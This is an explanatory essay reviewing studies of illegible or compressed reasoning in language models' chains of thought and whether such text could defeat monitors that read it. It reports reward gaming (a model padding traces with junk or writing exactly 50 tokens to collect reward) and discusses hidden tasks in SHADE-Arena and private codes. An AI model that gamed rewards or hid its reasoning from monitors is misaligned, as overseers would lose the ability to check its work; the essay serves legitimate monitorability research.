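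In several runs with a temperature of 1.5 and a small entropy bonus, accuracy on GSM8K rose or held steady while nonsense spread through the text. In one example, the model has to work out how long someone must babysit to afford an $800 phone after trading in an old one for $240. Fragments of Korean, Thai and computer code interrupt nearly every sentence, but the trace still contains the steps in plain English: $800 − $240 = $560, and $560 ÷ $80 = 7 weeks. The researchers found this pattern in nearly all their examples. Odd tokens sometimes replaced names or the phrases that introduce a step, but the steps stayed readable.

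The nonsense mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the entropy bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, so outcome rewards alone did not produce it in this setting. The bonus directly rewarded uncertainty. The high temperature put odd tokens into the text even when the model gave them low probability, so the model had to learn to work around the noise.

The run on Big-Math is better evidence of a learned habit. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 64,000 problems at temperature 1.5, with no entropy bonus. When they then ran it at temperature 1, it still produced some nonsense but could answer correctly. Asked how many walnut trees a park with four will have after workers plant six more, it wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees" and correctly answered 10. The researchers don't know why this run needed no entropy bonus when the GSM8K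 runs did. They suggest that the model may first have become more decisive to cope with the high temperature, and only later learned to tolerate more noise.

Some of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate GSM8K runs that started from different random seeds. If chance alone had determined which odd tokens became common, the runs should have had few of them in common. Something the runs shared must have favoured these tokens, perhaps the starting model's tendencies, though chance associations may still have helped them spread.

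Temperature matters in larger models too. DeepSeek-AI lowered it from 1 to 0.7 for the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning because higher temperatures at that stage led to incoherent text, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

The SPAR researchers also tried rewarding models for writing differently. A KL penalty normally discourages a model from moving away from a reference copy of itself. The researchers gave the penalty a negative coefficient, between −0.001 and −0.1, which turned it into a reward for moving away. The models often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. This was an easy way to collect the reward, because junk added after the solution can't spoil the solution. When the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.3, models trained with a coefficient of −0.05 often still wrote fully readable text, even after two passes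 through GSM8K.

When asked what the strange tokens meant, the models restated the solution or referred to tokens they hadn't written. This is weak evidence that the tokens meant nothing, since a model could use a token without being able to explain it.

### What happened when tokens were scarce

The same researchers expected token budgets to work differently. A model that has to be brief might compress its reasoning into something effective but unreadable. They told the 7-billion-parameter model its budget in the prompt and used a reward of this form:

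reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − *a* × |budget − tokens used|

Here *a* sets the size of the penalty for missing the budget. The researchers first mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model used about 270 tokens with a budget of 10, and its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 88.8% with a budget of 500. Its writing had become shorter but was still clear. With the larger budget, it sometimes had tokens left over. After solving one problem about the number of ways to take a two-part test, it made up a "Problem 2" from the budget instructions and discussed that too.

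A longer run with a budget of 50 tokens on every problem produced worse results. By the end, after about 30,000 examples, the model had mostly stopped calculating. On a question about a 200-metre race, it wrote "The speed of A and B are known", repeated "The result is 14 meters", and answered 14 instead of the correct 56. The model had learned to write exactly 50 tokens, which the reward function rewarded.

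The researchers then stopped penalizing small misses, which helped somewhat, and tried reducing the budget gradually. That run ended with responses of about 180 tokens and an accuracy of 47%, down from a peak of 80%. The reasoning was not always coherent, but it was generally legible. The researchers found no good example in any of these experiments of compressed reasoning that was unreadable but effective. They find this somewhat reassuring because many leading models now train with token budgets.

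It is unclear how far that reassurance extends. A model with 7 billion parameters may be too small to invent a good shorthand, and these runs were short by the standards of a large laboratory. The researchers note that larger models or better reward functions might succeed. Their settings were also unrealistic in ways that favour nonsense. A temperature of 1.5 damages the final answer as well as the trace, and no developer would want to reward a model for drifting away from ordinary language.

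The study also doesn't establish that the gibberish was useless. The researchers judged that by reading the traces, which is persuasive for a sum like 4 + 6 but would be less so for a hard proof. In a footnote, they suggest a stronger test, which is to train one copy of the starting model on the traces with the gibberish deleted and another on the unedited traces, then compare the two. A commenter under the study expected that, with longer training, models would begin to make use of the gibberish in some contexts because it was already there.

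### Successful gibberish in a larger model

Meta saw strange text spread in a more realistic setting while training CWM, a model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming contests and software engineering. The engineering tasks could run to 128 rounds of commands and 131,000 tokens. *CWM* reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase later if some attempts that contain gibberish succeed, because training then reinforces them. This happened especially in the software engineering tasks.

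The initial decline is expected if gibberish is harmful on average. The later rise suggests that a few successes can reverse the trend, and a task with 128 rounds gives a model many chances to recover after writing nonsense. Meta used groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty. It did not divide by length or by the standard deviation, so neither division can be the cause.

Meta rejected an attempt if it contained even one token that was among roughly the rarest fifth of the model's vocabulary and that the model had given a probability below about one in a million. Choosing at random from the whole vocabulary would give the token a higher probability than that. According to Meta, the filter stopped the increase.

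The report doesn't include examples of the gibberish or information on how common it was or whether it helped. The observation therefore shows that reward can spread strange text in a serious training run, as the vestigial explanation requires, but a useful code could have spread in the same way. The filter detects tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, so it will miss a strange word once that word has become a habit.

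### Would a length penalty or a KL penalty remove it?

A length penalty lowers the reward for attempts that contain useless text. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct, but four use the 1,000 tokens they need and four add 50 useless ones. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the shorter attempts receive a reward of 0.900 and the longer ones 0.895. Length is the only source of difference in reward within the group. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the standard deviation, here 0.0025, which gives the shorter attempts an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Even a tiny penalty can therefore remove padding quickly on questions that a model has mastered.

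The same penalty has much less effect on harder questions. If half the attempts fail, the standard deviation comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong answers, and the 50 extra tokens change an attempt's advantage by only about 0.01. If the extra text happens to appear more often in successful attempts, that can easily outweigh the penalty. Meta's version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would keep the penalty's effect small even on questions the model has mastered.

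Many length penalties also exempt a lot of text. In mathematics and programming contests, Meta penalized correct answers only if they were longer than a threshold. Over 10,000 training steps, the threshold rose from 8,000 tokens to the maximum length of 64,000, which eliminated the penalty. Meta doesn't describe a similar penalty for the software engineering tasks, where the gibberish was worst, though those tasks also ran much longer. R1-Zero had a maximum length but no graded penalty below it.

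A maximum length can still affect what a model writes, because an attempt that runs out of room fails. Biddulph uses this to explain why OpenAI's coding agent dropped words such as "the" and "is" while writing long passages that he thinks were useless. In his account, the agent may have run out of room often enough to learn to drop small words, but not often enough to learn which lines of thought to skip.

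A target length can make the problem worse, because a model that has to write more than it has use for will pad its trace. A commenter under the SPAR study had trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to forecast events. Its traces were getting shorter because the task was too hard for it to reason about productively, so he penalized traces outside a chosen range. A range of 600 ± 400 tokens gave normal text. A range of 1,000 ± 200 gave strange text, with incoherent sentences about games consoles, and a target of around 1,600 gave complete gibberish. Higher temperatures sped up the change. He has lost the logs, so this is an anecdote, but it agrees with the invented "Problem 2".

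Biddulph has another reason to leave vestigial text alone, besides the risk of encouraging a private code. The text gives some hint of what the model used to consider, and he compares it to a fossil.

A KL penalty penalizes text that the reference copy would have been unlikely to write. Suppose the reference copy gives "marinade" a probability of one in a million at some point and the trained model gives it one in a hundred. The penalty for each appearance is then roughly the coefficient times 9.2, which is ln(10,000). With R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, that is about 0.009, tiny beside the +1 from a correct attempt. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would be 0.92.

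Even a weak penalty could eventually remove a strange word that was reinforced only by chance, because the penalty always pushes toward the reference copy, while the effects of chance go both ways and average out. This requires the reference copy to stay fixed, but R1-Zero's was replaced during training, so a strange word that survived until the next replacement became part of the new reference. A weak penalty would also fail to remove a word that regularly accompanies good reasoning, because the reinforcement from that association doesn't average out.

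A KL penalty discourages text that the reference copy would be unlikely to write, whether or not that text is useful. It would act against "Schedulers" in the middle of a sum, but also against an efficient new notation. It would have little effect on the loan officer's remarks about savings and master's degrees, because the reference copy would have written them too.

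## Is the strange text a shorthand that outsiders can still read?

A length penalty counts every token equally, so a model can reduce the penalty by giving up sooner on bad ideas, dropping small words, replacing long phrases with short ones, or skipping steps it can do internally. All of these except giving up sooner can make the trace harder for anyone else to follow.

People use shorthand in notes to themselves. A doctor might write "c/o SOB 3d, hx CHF" for a patient who complains of three days of shortness of breath and has a history of heart failure. The note is quicker to write than the full sentence and just as useful at the next appointment. Most patients couldn't read it, but another doctor could. According to the compression explanation, strange reasoning text works in roughly the same way.

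Saving tokens and staying readable to an informed outsider are separate tests, and text can pass one and fail the other. Text that looks abbreviated may not save any tokens, because fewer letters don't always mean fewer tokens.

### Do DeepSeek's abbreviations save tokens?

DeepSeek V3.2 is convenient for the token test because anyone can read its full traces, and DeepSeek has said that it trained the model with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. In 2026, 1a3orn gave the model logic puzzles about the order of events, each named after an animal. A program can generate endless puzzles of this kind, so the model had almost certainly never seen the ones it got. But the puzzles require only a narrow kind of reasoning.

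The traces grew terser as they went on. Near the beginning, the model wrote mostly complete sentences with an occasional missing verb. Much later, verbs and spaces were often missing. 1a3orn counted forms of "to be" and punctuation marks with no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4". As the traces went on, the forms of "to be" became rarer at several sampling temperatures, and the unspaced punctuation became more common. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, the illegible passages also cluster late in the trace, though gibberish is very different from clipped notes.

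This looks like compression. At one point the model even drew up a list of short names for the animals. But the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, has single tokens for strings that are common in ordinary writing, and "Dog" is far more common than "Dg". 1a3orn checked several of the names:

| Full name | Tokens | Short name | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
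| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of these short names saves tokens, and two of them add a token each time the model uses them. 1a3orn then restored the missing letters in a longer passage of the model's notes, which reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. The abbreviations had made this passage about 3% longer.

That comparison covers only part of the shorthand, because 1a3orn completed the shortened words but didn't restore the missing verbs and articles. Those would have taken more tokens, so dropping them probably did save some. You'd expect a length penalty to produce the clipped grammar, but not "Dg".

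Some of the model's abbreviations take more tokens than the words they replace. 1a3orn's explanation is that the model is imitating people, who do save a keystroke by writing "Dg". Its original training data include plenty of hasty human working, and someone halfway through a long logic puzzle writes much like this. A length penalty would favour that style over careful prose, but the model could copy the whole style, including the useless abbreviations, without learning which parts save tokens. Imitation may also explain why the traces become terser as they go on. Each new line depends on the text before it, so a few clipped lines make more of them likely.

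Most of the Chinese words in the traces make sense in context, such as 至少 ("at least"). They seemed at first to be better evidence of a new language, especially since DeepSeek had rewarded the model for avoiding them. 1a3orn also discusses the phrase 也不知到, which means nothing as written but sounds the same as 也不知道 ("also don't know"), because 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*. People usually enter Chinese by typing the sound in Latin letters and then choosing from a list of characters, so it's easy to pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type this way, so it almost certainly learned the mistake from text that people had typed. There would be no reason for other people's typing errors to appear in a language the model had invented.

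The typing error is evidence about where the words came from, but a borrowed abbreviation can still carry information. If "Dg" stands for the same event throughout a puzzle, the model may well rely on it, and a reader can follow it without much trouble. DeepSeek V3.2's notes are therefore readable, but they only sometimes save tokens.

Other models could have a shorthand that does save tokens. Tokenizers differ, so an abbreviation that wastes a token in one model might save one in another. A stricter penalty or a longer training run could also favour the habits that save tokens, even if the style began as an imitation of human notes. 1a3orn looked at hundreds of traces from open models and got the impression that their shorthand always imitated people's. But 1a3orn treats the odd vocabulary of OpenAI's early reasoning models as a separate phenomenon, and the puzzle results don't explain it.

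### How short can reasoning get?

1a3orn thinks models could make their English much more concise, which would leave them with less use for an exotic shorthand. A good essay by George Orwell or the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot contains far more information per sentence than a typical reasoning trace, and people can still read it. People who solve hard problems also tend to extend their existing language rather than replace it. The inventors of calculus added new notation to theirs, and nobody has made an important discovery by switching to Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones.

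One weakness of the human comparison is that people mostly use language to talk to one another, which keeps their words close to everyone else's, while a model's trace has no such audience during outcome-based reinforcement learning. Notation alone can also be a barrier, since a page of dense symbols and private abbreviations might count as English with additions and still be unreadable to most people.

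Lee (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models a wide range of instructions for shortening their reasoning and measured how much accuracy they lost. Shorter reasoning was less accurate, and the trade-off between length and accuracy was much the same even when the traces looked very different. Lee attributes this to each task's *token complexity*, the minimum number of tokens the model needs to solve it. The threshold is sharp on any one question, so the model fails below it and succeeds above it.

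If you know these minimums, you can work out the best accuracy that any average length allows. You give each question exactly the tokens it needs, starting with the cheapest, until the tokens run out:

best accuracy = *k* ÷ *n*, where *k* is the largest number for which *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₖ ≤ *n* × average length

Here *n* is the number of questions and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are their token complexities, from smallest to largest. Suppose four questions need 20, 40, 80 and 260 tokens, and the model may use 35 tokens on average, or 140 in all. The first three questions need exactly 140, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A model that spent 35 tokens on every question would solve only the first and score 25%.

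Lee found that models told to be brief fell far short of such limits. The invented example suggests that a model can gain a lot by writing less on easy questions, without changing its vocabulary.

The threshold also offers a way to recognize a real shorthand. If strange text carries more useful information per token, a model should need fewer tokens to solve a given question with it than with plain prose. In Lee's experiments, very different traces showed a similar trade-off, which suggests that none of the styles did this to any great extent. But those models were following instructions, and training might produce savings that nobody would think to ask for. Even so, the token budgets in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* produced no unreadable text that was also effective.

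### What can a reader recover from the card puzzle?

The card-puzzle transcript from Claude Mythos 5's training looks much less like ordinary human notes than DeepSeek's traces do. Anthropic found it while reviewing the model's behavior during reinforcement learning, a process described in its June 2026 system card. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, summarized them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers also read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

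The illegible reasoning was the researchers' most notable finding. They found little sign of deception and no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals. This is somewhat reassuring, but they would have had difficulty checking whether the summary of an illegible trace was right.

In the card puzzle, the model began in language that people could understand. In most attempts with long reasoning, the text gradually became what Anthropic calls "incomprehensible". That is too strong a word for some of it. The puzzle appears to be a version of FreeCell, a solitaire game in which the cards lie in columns and the player builds runs that go down in rank and alternate in colour. A few spare spaces, called cells, can each hold one card while the player digs for the cards underneath. This short piece comes from near the end of the printed transcript:

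> NEED:-t6-dig-(9♦8♠→10♣-✓-no-cell;-8♥→CELL-✗-FULL)-💀💀

Someone who knows FreeCell can take it apart:

| Symbols | Probable meaning | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| t6-dig | Clear cards from column 6 to reach one below | t1, t2 and t8 also appear, and FreeCell has eight columns |
| 9♦8♠→10♣ | Move the nine of diamonds and the eight of spades onto the ten of clubs | The ranks go down and the colours alternate |
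| ✓-no-cell | The move is legal and doesn't use a cell | The cards go straight to another column |
| 8♥→CELL | Park the eight of hearts in a cell | The same arrow marks the other moves |
| ✗-FULL | This is impossible because every cell is occupied | A list of three parked cards just before this ends in "FULL" |
| 💀💀 | The plan fails | Skulls follow other dead ends |

In plain English, the model next needs to move cards out of column 6. It can move the first two without using a cell, but the eight of hearts needs one and none is free, so the plan fails.

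The lines just before this piece show how the cells filled up, in the entries "{6♠}+2", "{6♠ 9♥}+1" and "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL". The first entry has one parked card and two free cells. Digging into columns 1 and 2 then adds the nine of hearts and the four of clubs. The parked cards and free cells always add up to three, so this version of the game seems to have three cells instead of FreeCell's usual four.

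An earlier passage fits that reading, because it gives a "chunk-cap" of 1 when three cards are parked. In FreeCell, the largest group of cards you can move together is one more than the number of empty cells, unless a column is also empty. With no empty cells, the limit would be one card.

Other parts of the transcript are harder to read. "Chunk" is evidently a run of cards, but it's not clear which ones, and a reader can only guess what happens at the "crack". "THE-TRIANGLE" would mean nothing to an outsider without the list that follows it, of three cards that all seem to need a cell at the same time. Four skulls follow the word "FOUR", and two or three follow other problems, so the number of skulls could be a count or just emphasis. The model also swears in German ("verdammt") and ends the excerpt with a long "ARGH". The excerpt doesn't show how the cards were laid out, so a reader can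 follow part of the argument but can't check whether it's correct.

So an informed outsider can recover a fair amount from this text, including rules of the game that the excerpt never states. This counts against the idea that the decodable parts are gibberish or an impenetrable code. The lists of parked cars look useful, because the model has to know which cells are free before it can choose a move, but being able to decode a passage doesn't prove that the model needed it.

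It's also unclear whether the style saves tokens. Anthropic prints the transcript without a token count or a plain version for comparison. Arrows and braces replace whole clauses, which should help. But many tokenizers include the space before a word in the word's token, so using a hyphen instead may add a token. Less common symbols can take several tokens each. The model also keeps returning to the same shortage of cells, and repeating a problem in shorthand can easily use more tokens than stating it once in English.

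In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, the blogger Belshaw was tempted to call the transcript compression rather than a language, partly because the model returns to intelligible writing when it addresses the user. This shows that the model can still write for other people, but it does little to distinguish between the explanations, since a model with a private code would also have to drop it to give a useful reply.

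The released model is much easier to follow, though still harder to follow than earlier ones. Anthropic tested each model in about 2,900 sessions, in which another model set up difficult scenarios and a third rated the results. One rating was for "illegible thinking", defined as thinking text that is hard to follow and doesn't resemble a person's. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this than three earlier Claude models. The published example has the Chinese word 证明, roughly "prove", in the middle of an English note about a backup file, but the word is easy enough to translate. Some people who tried the model before its release also complained about dense writing, so the style may not be confined to the trace.

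Mythos 5 wrote denser reasoning traces than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but was generally worse at hiding its intentions on tests such as SHADE-Arena. In these tests, a model attempts a hidden task while a monitor reads its reasoning. The monitor could evidently still use much of the text to detect the model's intentions.

### Can weaker models use the traces?

Decoding a passage by hand is slow, and a person looking for meaning may find more than is there. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, researchers used small models as readers instead. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from a law school admissions test. They cut the traces off at various points and gave the opening part to a small model to finish. The two main readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with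 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Each had up to 1,024 tokens to continue the reasoning.

The researchers call their measure *transfer utility*:

transfer utility = average of the small model's accuracy over all the cut-off points

Suppose a small model answers 20% of the questions correctly after reading a quarter of each trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 100% at the end. The transfer utility is the average of these figures, 55%. To score well, a trace has to provide usable material early. The researchers considered only traces that led to a correct answer, so a low score can't result from the stronger model getting the question wrong.

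A trace could cheat by giving the answer in its first line. A second measure therefore looks at where in each trace the small model first gets the answer right. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces in which this happens at cut-off point *x*, then

evenness = −Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) ÷ log(number of cut-off points)

The score is close to 0 when the first success nearly always comes at the same point, and 1 when it's equally likely at every point. A model would score low if it revealed everything at the start or left the crucial step until the end.

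OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, answering 81% of the questions correctly, but it ranked tenth or eleventh on transfer utility (the paper gives both). Its traces are fairly concise and contain little repetition. The researchers conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but leave out steps that weaker ones need.

The paper's figures support a narrower conclusion. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.35. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for transfer utility. Trace length correlated more strongly with transfer utility, at +0.68. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens per trace and ranked second for transfer utility, while Google's Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 and ranked seventh.

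A long trace might just give the small model more to copy, so the researchers adjusted for length. The new ranking still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. Traces that mentioned the correct answer early did not have higher transfer utility. A somewhat stronger reader, OLMo-3-7B, produced similar rankings.

The measure depends heavily on how much work a trace shows. A trace in ordinary English will score badly if it jumps from the second step to the sixth and the small model can't fill the gap. A length penalty can encourage such jumps, because writing down a step uses tokens even when the model writing the trace can do that step internally. Compression can therefore make a trace hard to use without producing any strange text, and a monitor that only looks for odd words would miss the skipped steps.

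The researchers also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak monitor can catch mistakes. They had small models judge whether traces were wrong. Some of the errors were natural, and a larger model had planted others inconspicuously. On the mathematics problems, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of flagged traces that were wrong was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Adjusting for length lowered these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48.

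The results differed widely between models. The researchers scored the monitor with F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. The average score fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on natural ones for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 0.90 to 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. In this test, GPT-OSS-120B was the more accurate model but was harder to check with a cheap monitor.

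On the science questions, transfer utility did not predict the monitor's performance once the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers think the small models lacked the factual knowledge to judge those traces, however clearly the steps were set out. That is also a reason not to treat the small models as informed outsiders, and they had no chance to study a particular model's habits either. A trace they couldn't follow might be clear to a chemist who had read fifty like it.

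Ordinary training is unlikely to correct low transfer utility by accident. Developers often train models on scores from reward models, which are models that rate text. Among traces that led to correct answers, the scores from three reward models had almost no relation to transfer utility. A developer who wants traces that a weaker model can use would probably have to reward that directly.

The researchers didn't test human readers. They also left out models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because outsiders get only summaries of their reasoning, so the ranking omits the closed models whose odd text has attracted the most attention.

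## Does the model need the strange text to reach its answer?

The obvious test is to remove the strange text and see how many answers change. Arun Jose did this in October 2025, in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, and people often cited his results in later arguments about whether the text helps the model reach its answer. He has since agreed that parts of the study are flawed.

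Jose tested ten reasoning models and four others on graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, removing the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o graded how illegible the traces were. DeepSeek-V3, one of the four non-reasoning models, almost never wrote illegible text, but R1 and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built from it, did. Jose therefore thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. He also found more illegibility on harder questions, even after adjusting for their longer traces.

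### Cutting the trace where it stops making sense

Jose ran the cutting test on QwQ. He had graded each trace in 5,000-character chunks, and most traces had five to ten. He cut the first chunk that scored 6 or higher for illegibility and everything after it. If that was the sixth chunk of ten, he cut half the trace. He then gave QwQ the rest as finished reasoning, so it had to answer immediately.

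QwQ did much worse. The paper reports a 53% loss of accuracy, while Jose's post about it reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers. The two figures are compatible if both are relative changes. Suppose QwQ normally got about 40 questions in 100 right. Losing 53% of those would leave about 19, and the wrong answers would rise from 60 to 81, an increase of roughly 35%. The real split between right and wrong answers may be different, because the grading also allowed for partially correct answers.

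Jose also tested whether illegible reasoning works better than legible reasoning. He had QwQ answer each question 100 times and checked whether the more illegible traces for that question led to more or fewer correct answers. He compared attempts at the same question because illegible traces are more common on hard questions, which would make them look harmful even if they weren't. The average correlation was 0.061, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but with 100 attempts per question, you'd often get 0.1 in either direction by chance.

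These two results can both be true, because a strange passage might be better than stopping early but no better than the plain English QwQ wrote on its other attempts.

### What else did the cut take away?

Readable reasoning can continue after strange text first appears in a trace. A commenter on *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* made up a trace that adds 43, 29, 86 and 12, with "marinade" and "disclaim" scattered between the running totals of 72, 158 and 170. The odd words contribute nothing, but if you cut the trace at the first "marinade", the model has only reached 72 and will probably give a wrong answer. A drop in accuracy after a cut therefore shows only that the removed text contained something useful, which might have been ordinary arithmetic.

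The commenter suggested having a capable model delete only the nonsensical words. Jose agreed that useful and useless words were probably mixed together, but doubted that a model could separate them. When he asked a Claude model to explain one of the illegible passages, its reply expressed only confusion. That passage contained the phrase "leading possibly to three product calculation", and the correct answer was three, so a model that deleted the whole passage as nonsense would have deleted the answer too.

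Forcing the model to answer right after the cut is also a problem. When Jose let QwQ continue reasoning instead, it very often wrote at least as much text as he had removed. Forcing an immediate answer prevents this, but it also removes any chance to finish reasoning, so either that or the loss of the strange text could lower accuracy. Cutting fully legible traces at the same points would help separate the two. If accuracy fell about as much, the strangeness of the missing text would have little to do with the drop. Other deletions have done much less harm. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) covers a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely reduced performance.

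Some of the drop may also be an off-distribution effect. A model normally answers after its reasoning has reached a conclusion, but after Jose's cut, QwQ had to answer from a trace that might stop mid-sentence. This could confuse it even if the missing text was worthless. Jose would be surprised if broken sentences explained the drop, since few proper sentences were left by that point in the trace. He did expect some loss from the unfamiliar situation, and pointed to earlier work in which training a model on paraphrased traces reduced its performance by about 3–4%. The effect was probably larger in his own test, because QwQ had no training to get it used to altered traces.

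Jose later repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results. This addresses the worry that a 5,000-character chunk might contain a lot of readable text alongside the gibberish that determined its score. The two larger objections remain, because the cut still removes everything that comes later and the model still has to answer from an unfamiliar trace.

Retraining the model on traces without the odd text would address the unfamiliarity. The commenter who was 90% confident that the loss would then be no more than 3% also guessed that more careful deletion could get it below 1%. Jose guessed the loss would be larger, but he was talking about models with traces as illegible as o3's, and he noted that R1's and QwQ's traces were fairly legible about half the time. Their forecasts are mostly about different models, so they disagree less than it first seems.

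### The same model on another company's servers

Jose ran the open models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting them, and his R1 requests went to a company called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot, didn't recognize the gibberish in Jose's examples as its normal behavior. It looked more like what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", the unrelated words and fragments that a badly configured server produces, almost as if the software were picking tokens at random. o3's traces, which keep repeating "illusions", look quite different.

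To check, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, three times each, with a different host. The first attempt used two hosts, but one of them, Azure, often returned no final answer, apparently because R1 ran out of room while still reasoning. The results in *r1 cot illegibility revisited* therefore come from the other host, Novita:

| R1's results | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
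|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. In one of those three, GPT-4o flagged chemical notation that might confuse readers who don't know it, but that notation comes from the subject matter more than from R1.

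A difference in numerical precision probably isn't the explanation. A host can save memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which can damage the model, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies used the same 8-bit precision. The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's copy was the faulty one. With about 300 traces from each host, the four-point difference in fully correct answers could easily be luck, but the difference of more than 11 points in incorrect answers is less likely to be.

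The gap was widest on the questions where Targon's traces were hardest to read. On questions where those traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Part of this gap may come from how nostalgebraist chose the questions. Those where Targon's traces were unusually bad also tend to be ones where Targon was unlucky, so Novita would look better on them even if the two copies were identical. This selection can't explain the overall difference, which covers all 100 questions.

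If Targon's server was faulty, the strangest R1 examples, including "Mom likes y'all base abstracts", are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a model, and they can't support Jose's comparison between R1 and V3. But a faulty server doesn't easily explain why Jose found legible text after every illegible trace, since nostalgebraist says a bad setup can garble final answers as well as traces.

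Jose found the rerun convincing. In a comment under *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, he said he should have tested R1's abilities on several hosts before choosing one, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. In hindsight, he thought a subset of the results would have made a mildly interesting blog post.

He still defends the two QwQ experiments as evidence that models get some use from illegible reasoning. He thinks the results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but isn't confident of that. He also disputed nostalgebraist's conclusion that the illegible text wasn't helping R1, because nostalgebraist had compared it only with readable text, not with no text at all. nostalgebraist accepted the distinction and said the original wording had been ambiguous. nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish was no better than nothing, but calls this a hunch.

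So the rerun removes most of the evidence about R1. It doesn't change the QwQ results, which are still weak evidence for the reasons the commenters gave. Jose thinks there is now better evidence from OpenAI's models, whose strange text can't be caused by outside hosts because they have none.

### How reliable is the judge?

All these scores depend on an AI judge, which can interpret "illegible" in several ways. Some readers told Jose that GPT-4o had given high illegibility scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. He thought this was a smaller problem than the faulty host.

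The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, from April 2026, describes failed attempts to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using AI judges to detect it. In a comment under Jose's post, its author added that different judges didn't seem to score text consistently, and that they might have been reacting to things such as Chinese words, even where the Chinese made sense in context. The author would use such scores to pick out traces worth reading, but not to decide whether a model needs the illegible text to reach its answer.

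The same comment describes another experiment, in which the researcher gave QwQ a complete trace, had it answer several times, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. Traces that were more illegible led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after an adjustment for length, so it isn't good evidence that the strange text helps. Illegible text tends to appear late in long traces, for reasons the researcher doesn't know, so a high illegibility score is partly a sign that the trace is long. Any study that compares illegible traces with legible ones has to account for this.

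Judging legibility more accurately still wouldn't show which text affected the answer. Du and colleagues tested the effect of individual steps on mathematics problems with readable traces. They stopped a small Qwen model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from there, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points. One trace included two passages about a possible mistake. The first made no difference to the chance of reaching the final answer, but after the second, which identified a wrong sign in the position of a point, the chance rose from 52% to 94%.

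The two steps look equally important in the text. Du and colleagues trained other models to spot consequential steps, which made up about 2% of all steps. In responses that ended in a correct answer, only 8–16% of the steps these models ranked highest were consequential. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect judge to about 72%. The trained models did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer, perhaps because mistakes are easier to spot than the steps that lead to a correct solution.

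A person who reads "marinade marinade marinade" and decides that it does nothing is making this kind of judgment with less evidence. They may well be right, but reading the text is a poor way to find out whether the model needs it.

Du and colleagues' method has an advantage over Jose's cut because the model continues freely from text it wrote itself. But the method can miss text that the model needs. If the model would write a certain step at that point in nearly every attempt, stopping just before or just after the step makes no difference to the result, even if the answer depends on that step.

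### When dots do as well as words

A cut can also lower accuracy even if the missing words meant nothing, because they may have served as filler tokens. Each token gives the model another forward pass, so removing 20,000 characters of nonsense also removes thousands of passes.

Early tests suggested that models couldn't use this extra computation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced the traces with rows of dots, varying their length from zero to as many tokens as the longest trace. The commercial models of the time did no better with dots than they did answering immediately.

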